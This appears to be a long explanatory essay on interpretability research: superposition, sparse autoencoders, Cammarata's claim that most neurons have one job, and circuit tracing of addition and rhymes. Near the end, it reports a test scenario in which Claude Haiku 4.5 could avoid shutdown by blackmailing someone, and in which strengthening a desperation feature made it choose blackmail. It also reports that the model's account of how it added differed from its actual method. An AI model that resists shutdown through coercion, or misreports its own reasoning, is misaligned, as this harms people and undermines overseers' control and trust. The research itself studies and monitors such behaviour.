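InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014, has a neuron that responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, argued that the neuron detects V shapes, which cats' faces and the fronts of cars share. Researchers had for years cited it as a neuron that detects two unrelated things, and Cammarata, who helped make it famous, had previously thought so too.

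The new description makes predictions that "cats and cars" does not. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a snail's shell or a dobermann's face. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the neuron responds to the nose of a bullet train and that round shapes suppress it.

A description can predict every response of a neuron without showing whether the network uses that neuron. The driving network described earlier adds p × tarmac to q × grass. With weights of p = 0 and q = 0.5, it would also steer correctly on every road with grass. The tarmac signal would follow each bend perfectly, and anyone who only watched it would think it guided the steering, but changing the signal would show that it has no effect on the steering.

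*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a successful test of this kind, on a language model designed to be easy to study. One neuron was active when a character in a story was hungry. When the researchers forced its activation far below zero, the model became much less likely to continue with "eat", "eating" or "ate", and more likely to produce unrelated verbs such as "spin" or "wonder".

Researchers can also alter the input. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes an image network whose activations suggested that it associated noodles with woks. Adding noodles to the corner of a picture made the network misclassify it 45% of the time, so the association did affect its answers.

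Altering part of a network can still mislead researchers about what that part does. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked a small language model which of two cities was a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. A reader might naturally conclude that the 12 selected neurons held the model's knowledge of capitals.

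Yavuz then set the same neurons to the values they took on questions about other countries, and the preference hardly changed. Their activations had been nearly the same for every question. The model needed that constant signal to answer well, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carried information specific to Paris. Disabling neurons can therefore stop a model from answering correctly even if those neurons don't store the answer.

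### Three features in two dimensions

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two examples from ResNet50, another image network. One neuron responded to lipstick and wild boars, and a second to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground.

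The superposition hypothesis explains such neurons by a shortage of space. Imagine a layer with only two neurons. Its activations are two numbers, so every state of the layer is a point on a flat surface, and each feature can have its own direction on that surface. Two features could take one neuron each. Three features cannot all be at right angles to one another, but they can point 120 degrees apart:

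A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

The first neuron's activation is −0.5 for both B and C, so that value alone is not enough to tell them apart, but the next layer can do so by using both neurons. It measures how strongly A is present by multiplying the first activation by 1 and the second by 0, then adding the results. It does the same for B and C with their own pairs of numbers, and it replaces any negative sum with zero.

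| Features present | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is read at its true strength. When two occur together, each is read at half its true strength, and when all three occur, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only if features are rare. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then only about 2% of the inputs that contain A also contain another feature. Layers with thousands of neurons have room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles, so they could in theory store many more features than they have neurons.

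If a network has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature, but this can also happen when there are enough neurons for every feature. For example, if two neurons represent two features as the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because the directions are at right angles. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number* explains that a purely linear system can mix its features in this way without changing its outward behaviour. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also distinguishes having more features than neurons from having neurons that respond to several features. A neuron that responds to both lipstick and wild boars is therefore weak evidence that a network has more features than neurons.

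### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

If features are spread over many neurons, researchers need to recover the original directions without knowing what they are. A sparse autoencoder attempts this by rewriting the activations as a combination of a few features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the formula for its first half:

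f = g(W(x − b₁) + b₂).

Here x is the list of activations from the network under study, and W, b₁ and b₂ are numbers that the autoencoder learns. The function g usually replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, f, is a much longer list with one strength for each feature, most of them zero. The second half of the autoencoder multiplies each strength by its feature's direction and adds the results to produce x̂, a copy of the original activations.

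In the standard version, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term is the squared distance between the activations and the copy. The second adds up the strengths of all the features, and λ sets the weight of this sum.

The three-feature example shows why the second term is necessary. When A and B are present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). The strengths 1, 1 and 0 reproduce this exactly, but so do 2, 2 and 1, because equal amounts of A, B and C cancel out. The second term is 2λ for the first set of strengths and 5λ for the second, so training favors the first, which happens to be correct.

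The same term can also produce wrong answers. When only A is present, an autoencoder that gives it strength s has a loss of (1 − s)² + λs, which is lowest at s = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.1, the strength is 0.95 instead of 1. Newer designs reduce this error, but another is harder to remove. Suppose A stands for French and B for cheese, and they often occur together. An autoencoder could describe French cheese using both features, with a penalty of 2λ, or learn a single direction for the combination, (0.5, 0.87), with a penalty of λ. It may then list French cheese as a basic feature, although the network stores French and cheese separately.

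### Useful features and a practical failure

The early results were encouraging. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They used an autoencoder to express the layer's activations as combinations of more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. A human rater who did not know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret. Artificially activating a feature also changed the model's output in the way the feature's description suggested.

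A year later, the AI company Anthropic extracted millions of features from one layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) describes the best-known one, for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge even in answers where it was irrelevant. This shows that the feature influenced the model's answers and was not just active when the subject came up. Anthropic acknowledged that a list of representations does not explain all the calculations that use them.

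Readable features can also be misleading. Autoencoders produce features that automated raters score as about equally interpretable whether the network is trained or still has random weights. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so the patterns in its features must come from the text or from the method. A researcher who finds a feature for legal language therefore needs to show that the trained network uses it.

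*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes how the interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' requests. Some requests were of kinds absent from the detector's training data. A linear probe, which reads the model's activations directly, was nearly perfect even on these unfamiliar requests, but classifiers that used the autoencoder's features did clearly worse on them. Training an autoencoder on chat conversations closed about half the gap. Probes also did worse when they read the autoencoder's copy of the activations instead of the originals, which suggests that the copy had lost some relevant information. The team then gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

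Arora and colleagues cite further studies in which methods trained on labelled examples beat autoencoders. But someone has to supply the labels. A team that wants to detect harmful requests can collect a few thousand of them, but it would have no reason to collect examples of a strange attachment to owls if it didn't yet know its model had one. An autoencoder's list of features might still reveal the attachment.

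### Going back to the neurons

Most researchers turned to autoencoders because they thought individual neurons were too muddled to study. Arora and colleagues tested part of this belief. They gave sentence openings such as "The parents …" and "The parent …" to a language model with eight billion weights, and looked for the smallest set of units that made it choose "are" or "is" correctly. They replaced every unit outside the set with its average activation, then did the reverse, replacing only the units in the set.

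About 200 neurons were enough to account for the choice almost perfectly, and removing them almost abolished it. It took about as many autoencoder features to do the same. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because they measured a layer's output after its weights had mixed the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the necessary set about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder features.

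Neurons also have the advantage of being the network's actual parts, so using them introduces no copying error. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) suggests that some of the features a transcoder learns are effectively individual neurons. A transcoder is like an autoencoder, but it learns to imitate a layer's calculation instead of copying its activations. For the features that matched a neuron, the neuron's activation predicted when the feature would be active with a median score of at least 0.977, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

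The 200 neurons could still be hard to interpret, because each may have many unrelated functions. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) had already reported clear examples of both single-meaning neurons and superposition in language models, so the dispute is largely about how common each is.

### Are neural networks already clean?

In his essay, Cammarata makes the much bolder claim that most neurons have one main job, which widens during training to include related cases. He calls this recursive generalization. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who looked at the neuron only after training might see two unrelated jobs. Another neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to apparently random strings of characters in web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, they also contained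 "pr" words.

His strongest evidence comes from InceptionV1. In the original network, he and his colleagues had found almost no readable neurons in the last layer. He then retrained it with improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep networks learn, and 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He did not change the network's size or its training data.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, where a large one has neurons for particular kinds. If a lack of space causes superposition, the smaller networks' neurons should instead have mixed more unrelated things.

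This is good evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1, but it does not rule out superposition in other networks or in the parts of InceptionV1 that nobody has described. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* discusses an earlier change to the design of language models that raised the share of neurons a person could quickly explain from 35% to 60%. The change may also have made some of the remaining features harder to find, so a rising share of readable neurons can hide a loss of readability elsewhere in the network.

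In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI language model. For 5,203 of them, or 1.7%, the description accounted for more than half of the variation in the neuron's activations. Cammarata now estimates, from a random sample of 500 neurons, that about 70% have one main meaning.

The two percentages measure different things, because a neuron can have one main meaning and still fail the 2023 test. The network is the same, so its neurons cannot have become easier to understand, and a random sample of 500 is accurate to within about four percentage points.

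Suppose a neuron responds to the Titanic. In a text of 1,000 tokens, ten are about the ship, and the neuron's activation is 10 on each of them. On the other 990 tokens, it is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, for reasons nobody has identified. Most people would say the neuron has one main function, because all its strongest activations are on tokens about the Titanic. But the description "Titanic" accounts for only 0.80 of the variance in its activations, which is about 1.79 in total. That is 45%, so the neuron is still unexplained by the old standard.

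Some of the increase may well be real, because the tools have improved greatly since 2023 and a person working with a modern model may notice patterns that GPT-4 missed. Nobody can tell how much of the increase this explains without applying the same test to both sets of descriptions. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point on his blog, thezvi, about comparing the 1.7% with Cammarata's figure for newer models.

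That figure comes from a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights. Neurons in such models can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts the two directions, or poles, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Counting poles makes the result look somewhat better than counting neurons would, because a neuron with a different job in each direction counts as two poles with one job each.

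### The objections and Cammarata's replies

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. A vague enough description can cover any list, as "things a visitor might photograph" covers a clock, a combination lock and an ostrich.

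A description of a neuron can sound right and still be wrong. In 2023, Jing Huang, Christopher Potts and colleagues tested the descriptions GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and altering the neurons had little or none of the effect the descriptions implied. Cammarata's descriptions may be much better, but the percentage of neurons judged to have a single function cannot establish that.

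He concedes in the essay that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing. The Titanic neuron's weaker activations, for example, include other voyages and steam engines. But he argues that the exact score matters little, and that the important question is why different things share a neuron. He revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the famous neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

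Cammarata goes further in a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. He says that whether a neuron has a single meaning is almost the wrong question, and that he would rather ask what it lets through to the rest of the network and what it keeps out. This answers the complaint about loose definitions, but it also makes the 90% figure less important to his case, because counting a neuron's meanings doesn't show what it lets through. That evidence has to come from altering neurons.

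Nanda also objects that understanding each neuron would not guarantee a complete picture, because neurons may mean something in combination that none of them means alone. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless on its own but form part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a representation of socks, and labelling both correctly would not reveal this.

Cammarata promised a technical paper on his experiments with language models. This appears to be *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Curt Tigges, Cammarata and others, which Goodfire published in November 2026. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that a Qwen model with 35 billion weights computes with few neurons at a time, and that short descriptions can predict when neurons will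 be strongly active. Predicting new activations is a better test of a description than judging whether it fits the old ones. But strong activations are the easier ones to predict, as the imaginary Titanic neuron shows.

### What groups of neurons do

Shilov and colleagues, most of whom also work at Goodfire, looked for combinations directly by recording which neurons mattered for the next word in ten million pieces of text and grouping those that mattered together unusually often. One group of six neurons makes a language model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". The model's preferred next word had an average probability of 57%, and removing the group changed that probability by an average of 42 percentage points.

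The researchers then did the reverse and switched off almost all of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers that contain the group, leaving only the six and four others that matter for many kinds of text. The probability changed by only eight points. Removing any one of the six had almost no effect, because the others made up for it. Someone who tested neurons one at a time could therefore have concluded that none of the six mattered.

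On 10.3% of new texts, the method found a group of at most 128 neurons that accounted for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Most of the groups did something simple, such as completing common phrases or suppressing a particular word, and fewer than 4% handled retrieval or calculation. The method examines only the last position in a text and misses groups that act across several words, so the true share could be much higher. These results do not yet support the claim that a network's behaviour is mostly readable in this way.

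The same answer can also depend on different neurons. In Cammarata's essay, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle with "Scar", the villain of *The Lion King*. With a group of 18 neurons removed, it answers "Simba", the hero. Yavuz tried similar riddles on three smaller models, using groups of 12 neurons. He replaced each group's activations with those from a simpler question, such as who the film's main character is, instead of removing the group.

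This reversed the model's preference in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested every subset of each group. Four neurons or fewer were enough to reverse the preference in 21 of the 28 cases, and in 17 of them, either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough. Saying that "these 12 neurons" produced the answer would be correct in one sense, but would wrongly suggest that the model needed all of them or could not have used others.

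For more abstract ideas, the groups of neurons may be very large. Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, asked a model to name the general pattern in a text, such as a tipping point, and the text's subject. Silencing one set of neurons made the model miss the tipping point in a text about politics but still identify the subject. Silencing another made it identify the subject of the same text as the physics of glass. It then named the pattern as the glass transition, which Nordfors's automatic scoring accepted as close enough to a tipping point. Each set contained at least 40,000 neurons, about 4% of the total, and very few of them served only one idea.

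Nordfors reports that silencing the same number of random neurons left the answers unchanged. But when the tipping-point neurons were silenced, the model's output described a text about ecosystems as nonsense full of invented terms, which looks like wider damage than the loss of one idea. The paper also does not explain how Nordfors chose the sets of neurons. If the result holds up, a list of what each neuron does would still not show where the model represents a tipping point.

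### Teaching a network's ideas to grandmasters

All these methods work best for ideas that people already have, such as hunger or the letter pattern "pr". A network might have learned something that no person knows. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to extract some of its ideas and teach them to people.

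AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared its activations along the line of play it preferred with those along worse lines, and looked for directions that separated the two. They kept a direction only if it fitted activations from AlphaZero's own games better than activations from human games, which suggested that the idea it represented was new to people. To check that the idea could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and required that version to choose better moves in other positions of the same kind.

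Four of the world's top grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on these ideas, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and tried a new set of puzzles. All four did better on the second set. With so few players, practice or easier puzzles could explain part of the improvement. The players may also have learned a more general lesson, such as to consider moves that look strange. Still, the result is evidence that people can learn some of what a network discovers beyond human knowledge.

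The grandmasters learned the ideas from examples, without verbal definitions, so they may have learned them much as a cyclist learns to balance. They may be able to play the right move without being able to say exactly what makes it right.

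## Can the steps behind a single answer be reconstructed?

Anthropic's 2024 language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence in training. Finding features for Texas and for capitals inside the model would not show which of these happened, because a feature can be active without affecting the answer.

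Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with circuit tracing, which produces an attribution graph, a map of the features behind one answer and how strongly each affected the next. The graph for this sentence showed that the model used Texas as an intermediate step and also used a more direct link between Dallas and Austin.

### From a prompt to a graph

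A language model consists mainly of alternating attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, and MLP layers, whose neurons process the information at each token. The researchers first trained a transcoder to imitate the MLP layers using 30 million features instead of neurons, and many of these features are readable.

The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers calculate how its activations differ from the original model's. They add this difference as "error nodes", which correct the imitation but which nobody can interpret. They also copy the original model's attention patterns and hold them fixed. These patterns determine how much each token draws on each earlier one.

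With the attention fixed, working out how much one feature contributes to another takes only a multiplication. The researchers multiply the strength of the first feature by the strength of its connection to the second. Suppose the part of the model that favours the word "Austin" receives these contributions (the numbers are invented):

| Source | Strength | Connection | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
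| "Texas" | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| "Say a capital" | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| "Dallas", directly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Error nodes | | | 2 |
| Total | | | 10 |

The Texas feature accounts for 40% of the total, and 20% is unexplained. The researchers then repeat this for that feature, for whatever contributed to it, and so on back to the words of the prompt.

The full graph is far too large to read, so researchers remove features and connections that contribute little. If they dropped everything below 15% in this example, they would lose the direct link from Dallas, although it is one of the real causes. They then group features with similar meanings by hand, which leaves a diagram of perhaps a dozen boxes.

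The graph describes only the imitation, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it named things that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, found using the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a sentence about Dallas would not have done that. They also chose their labels and groups before they saw the results, so they could not adjust the diagram to fit.

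### How Claude adds 36 and 59

At school, most people learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows a different method, which uses two parallel paths.

One path estimates the size of the sum. It includes a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other path deals only with the last digits. A feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

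If the model relied on these two paths alone, it would answer correctly whenever its estimate was within about five of the true sum. An estimate of 89 would produce 85, because 85 is closer to 89 than 95 is. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85, so that mistake could come from either method. But an estimate of 101 would produce 105, which forgetting to carry can't produce. Researchers can therefore use even a simplified account of the steps to predict which mistakes to look for.

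The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is a good description of how people add. But the graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before, with the estimate and the last digits on separate paths. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

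The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum, such as a reference to an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature helped the model predict that year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence for the label, because a feature that only stored the answer to "36 + 59" would have no effect on a journal's date. How the model detects that a reference requires addition is still unexplained.

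### A rhyme chosen in advance

Claude 3.5 Haiku writes one token at a time, but it appears to prepare rhymes in advance. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers artificially activated the features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the same point, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

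### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even there the researchers say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The addition and rhyme cases therefore show that such steps can exist and that researchers can sometimes find them, but not how the model usually works.

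The tests in the original model are also only partly independent of the graph. To change a feature, the researchers hold the activations up to a chosen layer at their altered values, so any direct effects before that layer must agree with the graph. Later effects could disagree, because the imitation may reach the right answer by steps the original model doesn't take, so the researchers give most weight to changes in the words the model produces.

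Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves another gap. For example, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph correctly showed a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it didn't explain why the model drew on that word and not on "visiting" or "sad".

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a way to answer it. An attention layer contains many components called heads, and each head gives every earlier token a score. The higher the score, the more the current token draws on it. The head calculates the score by multiplying two lists of numbers, one from the current token and one from the earlier token. If both lists are sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

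score = q₁k₁w₁₁ + q₁k₂w₁₂ + q₂k₁w₂₁ + …

The q's are the strengths of the current token's features, the k's are the strengths of the earlier token's features, and each w is the weight the head gives to that pair of features. The researchers can then list the pairs that contributed most.

For "Sally", the important heads gave high scores to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the calculation, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. They had to do this in 3 to 10% of all the heads at once. They suspect that other heads compensate when only a few change, much as the neurons that choose a word after "an" compensated for one another.

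This fills in part of the gap. A head divides its attention among tokens, so explaining why it attended to "Sally" may also require explaining why it didn't attend to the other words, and the researchers still have to look for those reasons by hand. In their new graphs, the effects that pass through MLP layers are no longer simple multiplications, as they were in the old ones, and an explanation may apply only to the prompt it came from.

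A graph's reliability also depends on how accurately its features are labelled. In an example from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers asked a model the colour of grass. Two active features looked almost identical, because both responded to the word "green" and made green-related words more likely in the output. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

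The second feature was about the codes web designers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue. They could tell the two features apart by looking at which later features each was connected to.

They then tested whether this helps in general, using ten groups of similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer, and a language model had to rank the features by how likely each was to be that one. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and guessing averages 0.5, the model scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature most. Adding the features' later connections improved the score to 0.381, and then adding the words each feature favoured improved it to 0.355. These results, which Anthropic presents as preliminary, suggest that the usual way of labelling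 features is barely better than guessing at identifying which of several similar features matters.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Suppose a graph passes all these tests. It might still be only one of several good explanations, and a network with four neurons is enough to show how. Its job is to answer yes if exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is 1, and no if both or neither are. Each neuron replaces a negative result with zero:

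h₁ = a − b, h₂ = b − a, h₃ = a + b, h₄ = a + b − 1.

The output is 0.5h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 0.5h₃ − h₄, and anything above 0.25 counts as yes.

A researcher who switches off h₃ and h₄ will find that the network still gets every case right, and could conclude that it works by checking whether the inputs differ. A colleague who switches off h₁ and h₂ instead will also find that it gets every case right, and could conclude that it counts the ones and makes a correction when there are two.

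| Inputs | h₁ and h₂ only | h₃ and h₄ only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two circuits share no neurons and give the same answer for every input the network was built for. Their answers differ in the last row, where an input is 2, a value it was never meant to have. There, the first researcher would correctly predict a yes and the second would wrongly predict a no. Unless someone tries a 2, the researchers can't tell from the network's behaviour that their explanations differ.

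In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues looked for this problem systematically. They trained very small networks on logical tasks like this one so that they could list every possible explanation. They found many circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit often had many possible interpretations. When they started with candidate algorithms and searched for them in the network, several fitted, and the same algorithm could fit in more than one place.

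Small networks on simple tasks may be unusually ambiguous, because a larger task gives wrong explanations more chances to fail, but the problem also occurs elsewhere. In the riddles about film characters described earlier, either of two separate sets of neurons could often reverse a model's answer on its own. Cammarata also reports that he and Chris Olah misread one of the best-known circuits in an image network, which connected a car feature to a set of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he interprets the same connections as an ordinary case of combining simpler parts.

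Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. If its purpose is to predict or change what a network does, two explanations that succeed are both useful. Having two is more of a problem for an investigator who has to say why a model refused someone a loan. One correct circuit might use the applicant's income and another her postcode, and telling her about only one could mislead her.

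### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In a well-known demonstration, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it what the people were feeling. The scanner takes thousands of measurements, and some will look like a response by chance. When the neuroscientists analyzed the data without correcting for this, they found apparent activity in the salmon's brain.

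Interpretability researchers can run a similar check by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones. Julius Adebayo and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to an image network's answer. For some popular methods, the maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the weights. If a network that cannot recognise birds produces the same convincing outline of a bird as the trained network, the outline probably comes from the picture itself.

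The random networks in which autoencoders found readable features are another example. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues argue that the problem also affects probes and even some methods that alter the network. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate that has to do better than one the same method produces for a randomised network.

The best results from circuit tracing are better supported than a saliency map. Changing one feature moved a predicted date from 1995 to 1998, in a direction the researchers could state beforehand, and it is hard to see how a random network could do the same. Comparison with a random network is still a useful check for the many graphs that nobody has tested so thoroughly.

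### A chip with no secrets

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested methods that neuroscientists use to explain brains on a machine that people already understood. They simulated all 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early Apple and Atari computers, as it ran three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They then used the methods to analyse recordings of the simulated chip's activity.

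One method was to disable the transistors one at a time and see which games still started. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. Each transistor performs a tiny step in some general operation, such as adding two numbers, and only one game happened to depend on that step in a way the test could detect. A researcher who got the same result in a brain might have announced that she had found the region for *Donkey Kong*, even though the chip has no part dedicated to that game.

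Jonas and Kording had complete recordings and could disable any part and start again. They still could not recover an explanation that an engineer would accept, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and memory, and these carry out a program. More data of the same kind would not have helped much, because they already had nearly all of it.

The study gives reason for caution about one style of research, but it doesn't prove that machines of this kind can't be explained, since engineers do understand the chip. Jonas and Kording also tested fairly crude measures, and three games are a very narrow sample of what a processor can do. Circuit tracing starts from a proposed sequence of steps and tests each one by swapping in a different value, which is closer to how an engineer would investigate an unfamiliar chip. However, researchers using it have no circuit diagram to check the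 result against.

### Does a short description exist?

Unlike the chip, a neural network is not planned in parts that people can understand. Kording and Timothy Lillicrap explore this difference in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019). A programmer can write a network that learns to recognise objects in under 100 lines of code. After training, its millions of weights hold what it has learned about dogs, chairs, shadows and everything else in its pictures.

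They argue that people understand something when they have a description short enough to hold in mind and reason with. The code that trains the network is that short, but the trained network may have no such description, because much of its ability comes from a huge number of details about the world, and a description without them would not capture that ability. They suspect the same is true of brains, so the rules by which a brain learns may be much easier to understand than the result of that learning.

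If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main job, researchers could trace an answer through the network's own neurons, with no imitation and no error nodes. But a list of those jobs would not necessarily be short. Even for GPT-2 XL, ten-word descriptions of all 307,200 neurons would come to about three million words. Reading them would take more than 200 hours, and the reader would still not know how the neurons were connected.

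The argument is strongest when applied to understanding a whole network at once. A single ability can have a short description even if the network doesn't, as with the network that learned to add by rotation. The account of 36 + 59 also fits into a paragraph. It leaves out a lot, including how the model recognises that it should add, but it is enough to explain why the answer ends in 5. Lillicrap and Kording's conclusion doesn't settle how many of a model's abilities are like addition and how many are like recognising a dog.

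### Prediction and repair

A partial explanation of a network can be useful, just as a doctor can prescribe a drug without fully knowing how it works. The researchers who tested the two "green" features also applied their method to a fictional scenario in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. The model normally refuses, and it usually recognises the scenario as a test. Several features seemed to concern desperation, but only one was connected to later features that suggested acting on it. Of these desperation features, only that one made the model choose blackmail when strengthened. A developer who wanted to watch for this behaviour would know which feature to monitor.

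Successful repairs are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which one language model edited another's weights directly, without further training. Changing 131,072 of the 800 million weights (0.016%) raised the edited model's score on a test of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. This result makes it look as if the editor knew exactly what was wrong.

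*Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026) reports that such edits stopped a model of the same size from getting stuck in loops. According to the researchers who made them, the edits could remove an obstacle but not add an ability the model lacked. The paper also notes that earlier work had not checked whether a simpler procedure, without a language model in charge, would have done as well.

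An editor that can try many changes and keep the ones that raise the score doesn't need to understand any of them. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* makes this objection and reports that the model tested seemed to combine simple arithmetic on nearby weights with general expectations, and did not follow the flow of information through the network. The change to the *Polymer* date is better evidence of understanding, because the researchers had said what the feature did before they used it somewhere new.

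### Anthropic and Google DeepMind change course

The largest interpretability teams have drawn practical conclusions from these difficulties. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. The team now works directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, choosing those where its skills are most useful.

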